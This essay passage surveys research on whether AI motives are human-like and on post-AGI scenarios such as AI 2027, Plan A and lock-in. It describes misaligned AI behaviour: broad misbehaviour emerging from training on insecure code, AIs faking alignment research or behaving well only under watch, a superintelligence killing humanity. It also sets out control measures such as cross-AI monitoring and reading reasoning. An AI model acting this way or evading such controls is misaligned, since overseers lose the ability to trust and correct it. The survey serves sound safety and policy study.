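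Marks and colleagues explain the result as a change in the model's estimate of who is speaking. If c is a possible character and y is an answer that the developers reward, then roughly

P(c | y) ∝ P(y | c) · P(c)

Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious programmer slips in an unrequested security hole half the time, while an honest one does so once in 1,000 tasks. After one such answer, the chance of malice rises to about a third, and after two it is over 99 per cent. But if a user has asked for insecure code, honest and malicious programmers would both write it, so the answer is little evidence of character. When researchers added such requests to the training examples, the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

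Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the theory, in which further training only updates such estimates, is too strong. Still, there is some evidence for the theory from inside the models. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that largely controlled the bad behaviour and also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

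This makes it more likely that the motives of today's assistants, so far as they have any, are organised like human ones. It is less reassuring about what those motives will be, because cruelty and resentment are human too. It also shows that a human-like system can still be far from predictable. The explanation is simple in hindsight, but the result surprised researchers who had worked with language models for years.

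### An actor is not the part

Yudkowsky (2023) doubts that training on human data makes a model deeply similar to people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting what people write is a different and harder task than writing like a person. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Its author could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model has to factor each number to predict the primes that follow. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper may require knowing how the experiment will turn out.

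An actress who can predict someone's mistakes well enough to play him convincingly would not necessarily make those mistakes herself. So training on human text does not limit a model to human ability, and Yudkowsky adds that it would be surprising if a machine built for a harder task thought the way people do.

Readers challenged the last step. One commenter objected that being human is not a task with a fixed level of difficulty, since cleverer people do better at it. The commenter added that if the question is whether GPT thinks like a human, it matters whether the two tasks differ, not which is harder. Yudkowsky accepted the more modest claim that some of what GPT has to predict is beyond human ability. That is enough to refute the view that imitation makes a superhuman machine impossible. But it barely weakens the claim about concepts, because the actress needs a very good understanding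 of the person she plays. The argument mainly casts doubt on the claim about motives.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discussed the motives of a superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, summarised and criticised their case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). On his summary, Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. A superintelligence with such drives would most want a world that is worthless to people, and would be powerful enough to get one. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but gave them a liking for sex and sweet food rather than a desire for descendants. Once people had the technology, they invented condoms and ice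 cream, which satisfy those likings without helping people reproduce.

Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution leaves out an important difference. Evolution could not have made people care about reproductive fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model already has a concept of honesty when its developers start rewarding honest answers, so training can build on that human concept. This makes human motives more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because someone can understand honesty without being honest.

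The behaviour of current models does not settle the question. People who picture the model as an alien wearing a mask call it a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Others, at the opposite extreme, compare it to a computer's operating system, with no aims apart from those of the characters it runs. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message, rather than answer it. The user was tossing a coin to choose between a problem about dice and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Claude made the coin land on the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning 1 per cent. The model it was trained from typically gave heads and tails about equal chances.

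The Assistant's preferences had spread to text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This is hard to reconcile with the model being a pure simulator, but most people would share those preferences. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know which view is right.

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both should count, though not equally. Developers train assistants to be polite and helpful, so we would expect them to be polite whether they are kind or only acting. Human-like behaviour that nobody trained for is better evidence that a model resembles people. For example, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, it sometimes wrote as if it were panicking and then reasoned worse, as a panicking person might.

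### When reward replaces imitation

One reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked that by 2024 the question of what a pure text predictor could do no longer mattered much in practice, because developers were adding many other kinds of training. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for success. A system that solves a mathematics problem gets the reward whether or not a person would have solved it that way.

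A common method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from the version that imitated people. If π₀(y) is the probability that the earlier version gives answer y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the earlier version gives a human-sounding answer 99 per cent of the time and a strange one 1 per cent of the time, and the strange answer earns one more unit of reward. The strange answer's share rises to about 3 per cent if the penalty's weight, β, is 1, and to more than 99 per cent if β is 0.1. Human habits survive when the penalty is strong, or when they earn about as much reward as the alternatives.

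DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without imitating people. Silver and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules and had it play against itself. They also trained a network on the moves of human players, and that network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. In this case, getting the strongest player meant giving up some resemblance to human play.

AlphaZero, which also learned without human games, still shared many chess concepts with grandmasters. Huh and colleagues would expect this overlap, because the program and the grandmasters play on the same board. The Go result is a warning about how such programs may behave, but it isn't evidence about their motives, because DeepMind's researchers chose the program's only goal.

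Marks and colleagues think reinforcement learning will usually adapt the characters a language model has already learned instead of building a new source of goals. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The evidence on how much a model learns at this stage is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

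Marks and colleagues expect the human influence to weaken if developers greatly expand this later training, especially for work unlike anything in human experience, such as running hundreds of factories at once or interpreting raw genetic data. Developers expanded this training substantially in 2025, and the group did not find that their theory had become a worse guide to behaviour. However, they were judging their own theory and relied on impressions rather than measurements.

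There are also signs of change in how models reason. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for bad intentions. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research published some of this reasoning, and Carlsmith found parts of it creepy and felt that he was looking at a "strange, alien mind". In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. A system can have ordinary motives and still write reasoning that nobody can follow, but people then lose one of their best ways of finding out what its motives are.

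### How close a likeness safety requires

Carlsmith accepts that future AIs may well have strange motives but argues that this need not be fatal. Yudkowsky distinguishes a sovereign AI, which people would trust to shape the whole future without correction, from a corrigible one, which lets people correct it or switch it off. Carlsmith agrees that a sovereign AI's values might have to be almost exactly right, because the AI would push them to extremes. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that these can tolerate more error.

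He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The two AIs might behave differently in some bizarre case. But two people may also disagree about whether an unusual statement is a lie, and those who trust one of them in everyday life do not usually conclude that the other is a fraud. The important questions are whether schmonesty goes wrong in situations the AI actually meets, and whether the result is a bid for power or only an odd remark.

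Similarly, programs that recognise cats make mistakes no person would make, so their concept of a cat evidently differs from ours, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Carlsmith adds that recognising a cat requires a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible. He wants an AI to use its concept of honesty to rule out dishonest actions, not to search for the most honest action possible.

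The argument is persuasive about ordinary errors, but it does not cover an AI that behaves well because it expects bad behavior to be caught, and Carlsmith admits he is very worried about that case. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that among an AI's many preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so it would always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI could want more without deciding to seize it, because other motives and outside restrictions might hold it back, as they do most ambitious people. That reply weakens as the AI grows more powerful and the restrictions matter less to it.

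Giving an AI human motives would not fully protect people from a takeover either. The usual argument for why AIs would seek power implies that even an AI that wanted exactly what humanity wants would take over, because it could then do more good. People who plan to stay in charge have as much reason to worry about a benevolent ruler as about an alien one, though they would presumably be better off under the benevolent one.

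Carlsmith's case is strongest for AIs capable enough to do valuable research but not to escape all control. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid a sudden leap by testing each new level of ability under tight restrictions and continuing to train the AI on the work it is doing. If they can, the behaviour of one system will be useful evidence about the next. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in machines smarter than people, and he hopes earlier AIs will help find a better method before anyone has to do so.

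The human data is also changing. Later models learn partly from text about earlier AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues suggest that this may gradually build a concept of an AI assistant for each new model to draw on. After enough generations, a superintelligence might resemble its predecessors more than it resembles people. Its makers would then predict its behavior better by studying how those assistants had behaved than by studying human psychology.

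## Detailed scenarios that run past AGI

Anyone planning for such systems eventually has to say what will happen and in what order. Daniel Kokotajlo tried this in August 2021, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a year-by-year scenario that he meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but he stopped at 2026. In a 2025 announcement of his next scenario, *AI 2027*, he admitted that he had "chickened out".

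Kokotajlo (2021) wrote the story in *What 2026 looks like* forwards because, he explained, most authors know their ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events don't happen in order to prove a point. When a turn seemed implausible and he could think of nothing better, he kept it and moved on. He predicted that the world would soon diverge from his account, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce a story written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

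Kokotajlo's forecast did well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists what he foresaw more than a year before ChatGPT, including models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists some of his errors. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen. This is a better record than Kurzweil's, but it has the same limitation as evidence, because every year it covers came before AGI. The forecast also became famous partly because it turned out well, while people have largely forgotten the forecasts from 2021 that failed.

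### A forecast with two endings

By 2025 Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, left over safety concerns and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts. He and four co-authors extended the story past AGI in *AI 2027*, which follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The scenario opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can order a burrito but ask the user to confirm the purchase.

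The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors in a crisis, and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

*AI 2027* has two endings, which Pethokoukis (2026) summarises in *Superintelligence soon*. In the "race" ending, which was written first, a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone with a bioweapon. The more hopeful "slowdown" ending starts from roughly the same premises, but a committee of company and government figures controls the superintelligence. Life becomes wonderful in almost every way, although the committee could use its loyal machines to stay in power for good.

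The endings differ mainly in whether the AI is aligned, and in the second ending the main remaining question is who controls it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already thought these initial conditions worth settling, and the scenario adds dates and characters. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not claim to foresee much more than that. They called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, but with fewer useful past cases. They still thought it worth attempting, just as the American military finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan.

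The pace described in *AI 2027* now looks too fast, though perhaps not by much. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Their next scenario, published in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. Kokotajlo has said that many estimates that sounded exaggerated in 2025 are now common in the industry, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report based on one in the Washington Post. This is weak evidence, since people in the industry could share his mistakes.

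### The missing good outcome

*AI 2027* had no ending that its authors wanted, which was not unusual. In 2025 researchers held a workshop on post-AGI outcomes, and one of the organisers, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, came away thinking that nobody had yet proposed a plausible trajectory that respected human interests. He had also helped describe gradual disempowerment, so he was asking for a future in which the machines don't rebel and people keep some influence after the economy has stopped needing them.

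The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made a similar complaint a year later in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate or react unless they know what they are aiming for, and that people could not even picture AI going well.

AI Futures Project's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is an attempt to supply the picture. Alexander contributed some of the writing but is not one of its six authors, and his account of the plan gives his own opinions.

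### Recommending and predicting

*AI 2027* was a forecast and Plan A is a recommendation. The authors do not expect governments to adopt it. They do claim to predict what would follow if governments did. In symbols, a forecaster has to estimate

P(outcome) = P(plan) · P(outcome | plan) + P(no plan) · P(outcome | no plan)

while someone recommending a plan mainly has to show that P(good outcome | plan) is higher than it would be under the alternatives. P(plan) can be small without making the recommendation wrong. A doctor may rightly tell a patient to stop smoking even if most patients ignore the advice.

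*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that people broadly take *AI 2027* as a recommendation, whatever its authors say. A vivid story about a race with China may persuade some officials to speed up AI development.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the main reason for presenting a recommendation as a story, which is that writing the story tests the recommendation. Scenario scrutiny means trying to write a detailed, plausible account of a world in which a policy succeeds. The group thinks most proposals for handling AGI fail this test. Suppose someone proposes that inspectors approve every large training run. A scenario writer has to decide things that a policy paper can leave out, such as what the inspectors can measure, what happens on the day they refuse approval, and what a rival government does in the following month.

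Scrutiny is better at finding faults in a plan than at showing that the plan is sound. If nobody can write a believable story in which a plan succeeds, the plan is probably in trouble. But a believable story describes only one possible future, chosen by the writer. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, published a list of suggestions for further work, *Plan A* (2026), the day after it. He asks for a large set of competing scenarios and says that no rival plan has had nearly as much public testing in this form. Official planners already use sets of scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, offers British policymakers several futures, though it looks no further than 2030.

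### The agreement with China

Plan A begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, with companies racing towards an intelligence explosion. The American government fears that if it slows down alone, China will overtake it, so in 2029 it proposes a joint regime. Alexander explains that the authors take one liberty in having America make only good decisions. Every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The authors think China would agree because it shares some of America's fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

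Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to break it. It does this by controlling chips, in three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They find the existing ones. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records lead to the rest. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent.
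3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect, with equipment that lets each verify what the other is running. Alexander thinks this equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

The timetable depends partly on the estimate that inspectors would miss 1.5 per cent of the chips. In the scenario's calculation, China would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, even if it hid as many chips as it could and secretly trained a military AI on them. If inspectors found only 95 per cent, the hidden stock would be more than three times as large, and the safe period would presumably be shorter.

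Alexander also argues against waiting too long because arms agreements do not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had already undermined it. Another reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system that now needs a city-sized data centre might one day need only a university's computers, which nobody could reliably find. So the plan is to go as fast as safety allows and finish within a decade or two.

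### The 2030s

Most of the scenario takes place after AGI and before superintelligence. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, from the Japanese trade press, lays out the stages, and Alexander adds some of the figures:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause the development of new models. Companies keep running existing ones. |
| By 2030 | Most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. |
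| 2030–2035 | Developers raise AI capability in steps, up to the level of the best human experts. |
| 2033 | The United States introduces a citizen's dividend of $25,000 per person a year. |
| 2035 | AI does about 85 per cent of the work, and the economy grows by about 100 per cent a year. |
| 2035–2039 | Capability stays at the same ceiling while researchers work on alignment. |
| From 2040 | AIs take over some powers of government, and superintelligence follows. |

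The decade's safety depends on the pause at top-human level. The authors do not assume that these AIs are fully aligned, so they rely on control, which means keeping an AI where it can do no serious harm even if it is misaligned. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying out a model would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each system does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. People also read the systems' written reasoning, which Alexander expects to stay readable once companies no longer have to race. Alexander says that none of these measures would contain a true superintelligence.

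Meanwhile, billions of these AIs work on the alignment problem. A billion working for ten years would put in ten billion researcher-years. At first, though, people would have to get useful research from AIs that might be faking it, and having more AIs doesn't help much with that. The hope is that, at an early stage, people can use imperfect AIs to produce ones they can trust to do honest research.

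For everyone else, life changes very quickly. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that only 8 per cent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Because the government ties the dividend to the growth of computing power, it rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million by 2035, in dollars adjusted for a steep fall in prices. ITmedia gives a figure of around $1 million. The authors also have real wealth for the average person growing about 200-fold during the decade, which works out at about 70 per cent a year:

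200^(1/10) ≈ 1.70

Even the slow path includes far faster growth than any country has ever had. This growth also becomes a security problem. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The governments therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties can monitor.

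This part resembles Hanson's book on emulated minds. It keeps AI at roughly human ability, so it can apply familiar ideas about wages, ownership and rivalry between states without having to guess what an incomprehensible mind would do. Vinge would have called these systems weakly superhuman at most, because they are fast and numerous but none is far more capable than the best people.

### Too many assumptions, too many digits

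A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it had twenty essential steps and each was 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole would have a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

That would be a serious objection to a forecast. It matters less here, because the authors say the scenario is not their best guess about the future, and because many of its details, such as the flying cars, could change without affecting the rest, including the deal with China. But four steps have to succeed: China must agree, inspectors must find the chips, control must work, and researchers must solve alignment in time. If each were 80 per cent likely given the others before it, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 41 per cent. That might still be better than an uncontrolled race, the comparison the authors ask critics to make.

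Pethokoukis is less forgiving about details. He argues that a reader may dismiss a scenario if a key premise is plainly absurd, much as a legal maxim holds that a witness who lies about one thing may be lying about everything. He finds the economics of Plan A close to that point. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a bad growth estimate isn't evidence of dishonesty. But he is right about premises that support policies. Someone who doubts the growth figures should also doubt that a dividend could replace most people's wages by 2035.

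The figures look more exact than they can be. To reach $1.6 million in two years, the dividend has to multiply by eight each year. If it multiplied by four each year, which would still be extraordinary, it would reach $400,000. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement found a footnote saying that world output grows by "200x orders of magnitude", a factor with two hundred zeros, which was evidently a slip for 200 times. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended exact numbers in 2025, arguing that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague and that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. That is a good reason to publish the numbers, but people who have to set budgets should treat them as rough.

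Other critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon, and so see no reason to accept the downsides of a slowdown. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi's survey of the responses, found that this was the loudest objection. *Plan A* says companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Alexander concedes that if the 2040s bring only a few impressive inventions, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

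### If the agreement breaks

A more specific worry is about what accumulates during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had made the deal, because the means for an explosion would be waiting. How much this matters depends on how bad things would otherwise have been. Let d be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, r the risk if the deal breaks, s the risk if it holds, and q the chance that it breaks. The deal reduces the risk only if

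q·r + (1 − q)·s < d

Suppose that r is 50 per cent and s is 1 per cent. Someone who puts d at 99 per cent should want the deal however fragile it is, while someone who puts d at 10 per cent should want it only if the chance of collapse is below about 18 per cent. ITmedia reports that the authors put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent, so the deal's fragility matters for them, although they also count permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe.

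Their answer is what they call mutually assured compute destruction. If one country broke the agreement, the other could disable the computing power the violator needed to race. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander describes one way to do this, using software on the chips that would let either government halt them at any time. This makes a quick victory harder. It would also let either government stop machines that do 85 per cent of the other's work, which a government might hesitate to accept.

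In the same essay, Alexander responds to people who called the plan a global panopticon. He compares the rules on chips to American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and record their sales. Medicines remain cheap, and few patients feel that they live in a police state. The comparison works well for factories and large data centres, but it would fail if dangerous training became possible on small machines. The authors intend to finish the plan before then.

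### Where the political will comes from

A columnist wrote in Semafor's *View* that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the group had aimed at careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that people with more political skill would make it compelling. He has also said that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He expects a president to panic about AI one day and wants ideas like Plan A to be in public debate when that happens.

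This is a sensible reason to write a plan early, but it doesn't make each stage politically believable. A commenter on the announcement found a gap. In the scenario, America's leaders have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy must therefore be about China. The commenter argued that leaders who believed this would have both the motive and the legal means to take over the AI companies. Yet in Plan A the companies stay private. A government that nationalised them might still make the deal, but it would be much less likely that dozens of companies would share their research, as they do in the scenario.

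Later in the story, AI forecasters create the political will. They convince the voters and officials who consult them that the recommended policies will work and that the alternatives lead to mass poverty or worse. But during the same years, the safety plan treats AIs of this kind as possibly misaligned and keeps them under guard. Better forecasting would not remove this difficulty. People could check the forecasters' record on ordinary questions, such as next year's inflation, but they would have no such record on whether to hand power to machines, where an untrustworthy adviser would have the most to gain from misleading them.

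### After the handover

Once researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of the state. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but AIs have the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a launch for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, which Alexander says is only for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be certain that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time. So the plan moves Vinge's horizon from 2030 to 2040, or later if necessary. By then, the people who cross it will have spent years working with human-level AI and will know things about it that nobody can know now, although the delay does not help anyone in 2026 predict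 what lies past the horizon.

There is much less detail about the world beyond that point. Alexander writes that the superintelligences will solve whichever philosophical problems are solvable, predict whatever is predictable, and help governments choose the best future for humanity. AIs given different values by different countries or companies will settle their conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2004, but with one machine instead of many. Alexander describes who will work out what society will be like in 2060, but not what they will decide.

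The epilogue and a supplement on space go further and describe how people might divide the galaxies, including by auction. The authors kept this out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. Everyone receives a share of the universe and may sell it, and rules forbid slavery and torture. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that differences in wealth from before AGI would become permanent property rights over the cosmos. Some people would buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass would remain, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. Its author would otherwise be grateful for such a future.

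Predicting this inequality doesn't require knowing what a superintelligence would think, because the inequality follows from rules that people would write beforehand and aligned machines would then enforce. But the supplement says that it might take an advanced superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery in those rules. When a reader pressed the point, one of its authors replied that they had sketched concrete solutions to offer more than "handoff to the AIs", but that in practice people should by then mostly be handing such questions over.

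## Which decisions cannot be left to superintelligence

Leaving a question to a superintelligence makes sense only if the question can wait until a trustworthy one exists. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that many questions cannot wait that long. They reject an all-or-nothing view, close to Yudkowsky's in 2004, that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and the aligned AI solves everything else.

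### A century in a decade

Their argument begins with a thought experiment about speed, in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all arrive by 1935. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have come about three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Because people would not have thought any faster, the effect would have been the same as living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

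MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause an acceleration like this because of how quickly AI research effort is growing. They measure that effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. In early 2025 the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold. Together these trends allow

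2.5 × 10 = 25

times as many AI workers of the same quality each year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, and growth of 2,400 per cent is 600 times as fast. This hardly affects the total while AIs do little research. Once they do as much as humans, which the paper considers likely within two decades, their growth rate dominates.

Making research ten times as fast takes far more than ten times as many researchers, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. If human effort keeps growing by 4 per cent a year, a century of research uses

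(1.04^100 − 1) / 0.04 ≈ 1,240

times this year's effort. Ten years of annual doubling supply 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times. This rough sum leaves out the waste when many people work on the same problem at once, but it comes close to the paper's own model, in which effort has to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

The paper then estimates how much AI research effort would grow in the ten years after it matched human effort:

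| Growth over ten years | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Slow experiments and a shortage of laboratories would hold research back, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even the conservative case exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. (A later passage gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which does not match the table, but the argument works with the lower number.)

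The margin looks enormous, but it measures only the increase in thinking. If some step in developing a drug takes five years however it is planned, a thousand times more thought won't shorten it. The paper replies that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That may be right, but a century of progress in mathematics would trouble governments much less than a century of progress in weapons. Still, the case against deferral doesn't require the full tenfold acceleration, because parliaments already struggle to keep up with digital technology and would struggle more if it moved even three times as fast.

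### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it will greatly affect how good life is, now and in the future. Examples include AI takeover, new weapons, the concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of space, competition that rewards recklessness, and AI that is better at persuading people than at informing them. They also count opportunities, such as the chance to share vast new wealth, because people could waste them.

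Some of these decisions would arise even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. A large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, their waste heat alone would eventually warm the planet by tens of degrees. If each running copy of an AI had a vote, the AI that copied itself fastest would win the election.

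The list is surely incomplete. The paper acknowledges that technologies nobody has imagined might make up most of what is coming, and that someone in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's problems. It therefore favours measures that would help with almost any problem, such as better advice for governments, over detailed plans for each item.

### When waiting fails

Some deferral is sensible, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say. If AI will soon find drugs much faster than people can, extra searching by hand helps patients only until AI takes over. They also see little to gain from preparing for nanotechnology now, because they expect it to arrive late in the process, when people will have better advice.

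Waiting for superintelligence does not help with challenges that arrive before it does. An AI might be able to help a small group seize a country well before anyone has a superintelligence that could govern wisely. The authors think such a coup would be easier than a takeover by AI alone, since the plotters would start with money, public office or troops. A superintelligence built afterwards could not be expected to restore the old balance of power, because the plotters would control it.

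People can sometimes delay the challenge instead. If governments agreed that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide consent, they could wait for superintelligent advice before deciding who should own other stars. This also defers a decision, but someone has to arrange the delay in advance.

The chance to act on a problem can also disappear long before the problem becomes urgent. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may influence how many drones they build during an intelligence explosion. Precedents can last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on space by around 2027.

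Other work takes time no matter who does it. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to trust one another enough to sign it. Politicians serve terms of several years, and replacing a company's chief executive can take months or years. The people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may therefore still be in charge when the most important decisions are made, and they will rely partly on what they already know.

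Rivals find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know who will win, a condition philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence, China has a 20 per cent chance, and the winner takes everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that China should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it. To see how much room this leaves for a deal, suppose that the value u of a share s grows with its square root:

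u(s) = √s

China's gamble is then worth 0.2, the same as a guaranteed 4 per cent share. America's is worth 0.8, the same as a guaranteed 64 per cent. The two could divide the remaining 32 per cent in any way and both be better off than if they raced. After the race, the winner would have everything and no selfish reason to share it.

This bargain requires the rivals to roughly agree on the odds. If America put its chances at 90 per cent and China put its own at 60 per cent, they would demand at least 81 and 36 per cent, which together exceed the whole. The winner would also have to keep its promise, and the paper concedes that making such a promise credible is very hard.

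Finally, people can influence who gets superintelligent help, how soon and of what kind. When the paper appeared, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. If such restrictions remain once AI gives better advice than any human expert, the officials making the hardest decisions may get the worst advice. If only a few company bosses had access, nobody else could check what they were doing. The AI's character matters too, because a flattering adviser would help a politician do whatever he already wanted, even if it could have told him why he was wrong.

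### Why an early choice might last

There would be less reason to hurry if later generations could easily undo a bad decision. But Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could make some decisions nearly permanent. They define a feature of society as locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. A locked-in feature can still vary over time. For example, a society could be locked into alternating between boom and slump forever.

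Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, explains how a government that dominated the world could use AGI to make a constitution last:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI power over the machines that do military and police work.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
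4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions have not drifted.

The last step would be like letting Americans summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way. The scheme works only if the builders can align an AGI very precisely.

Rulers have usually lost control because they died, because they could not choose what their successors would value, or because an invention or a foreign army disrupted their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove each of these obstacles. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A dictator who could design his subjects' preferences would not need to spy on them. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles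 them first could keep them indefinitely.

The technology for permanent rule need not exist at the start. Leaders who can secure ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each stage, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which would last roughly ten thousand years in total. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the chance of never falling is about 81 per cent. The regime would therefore have to become more secure quickly, and the mechanisms described in the essay are reasons to think it could.

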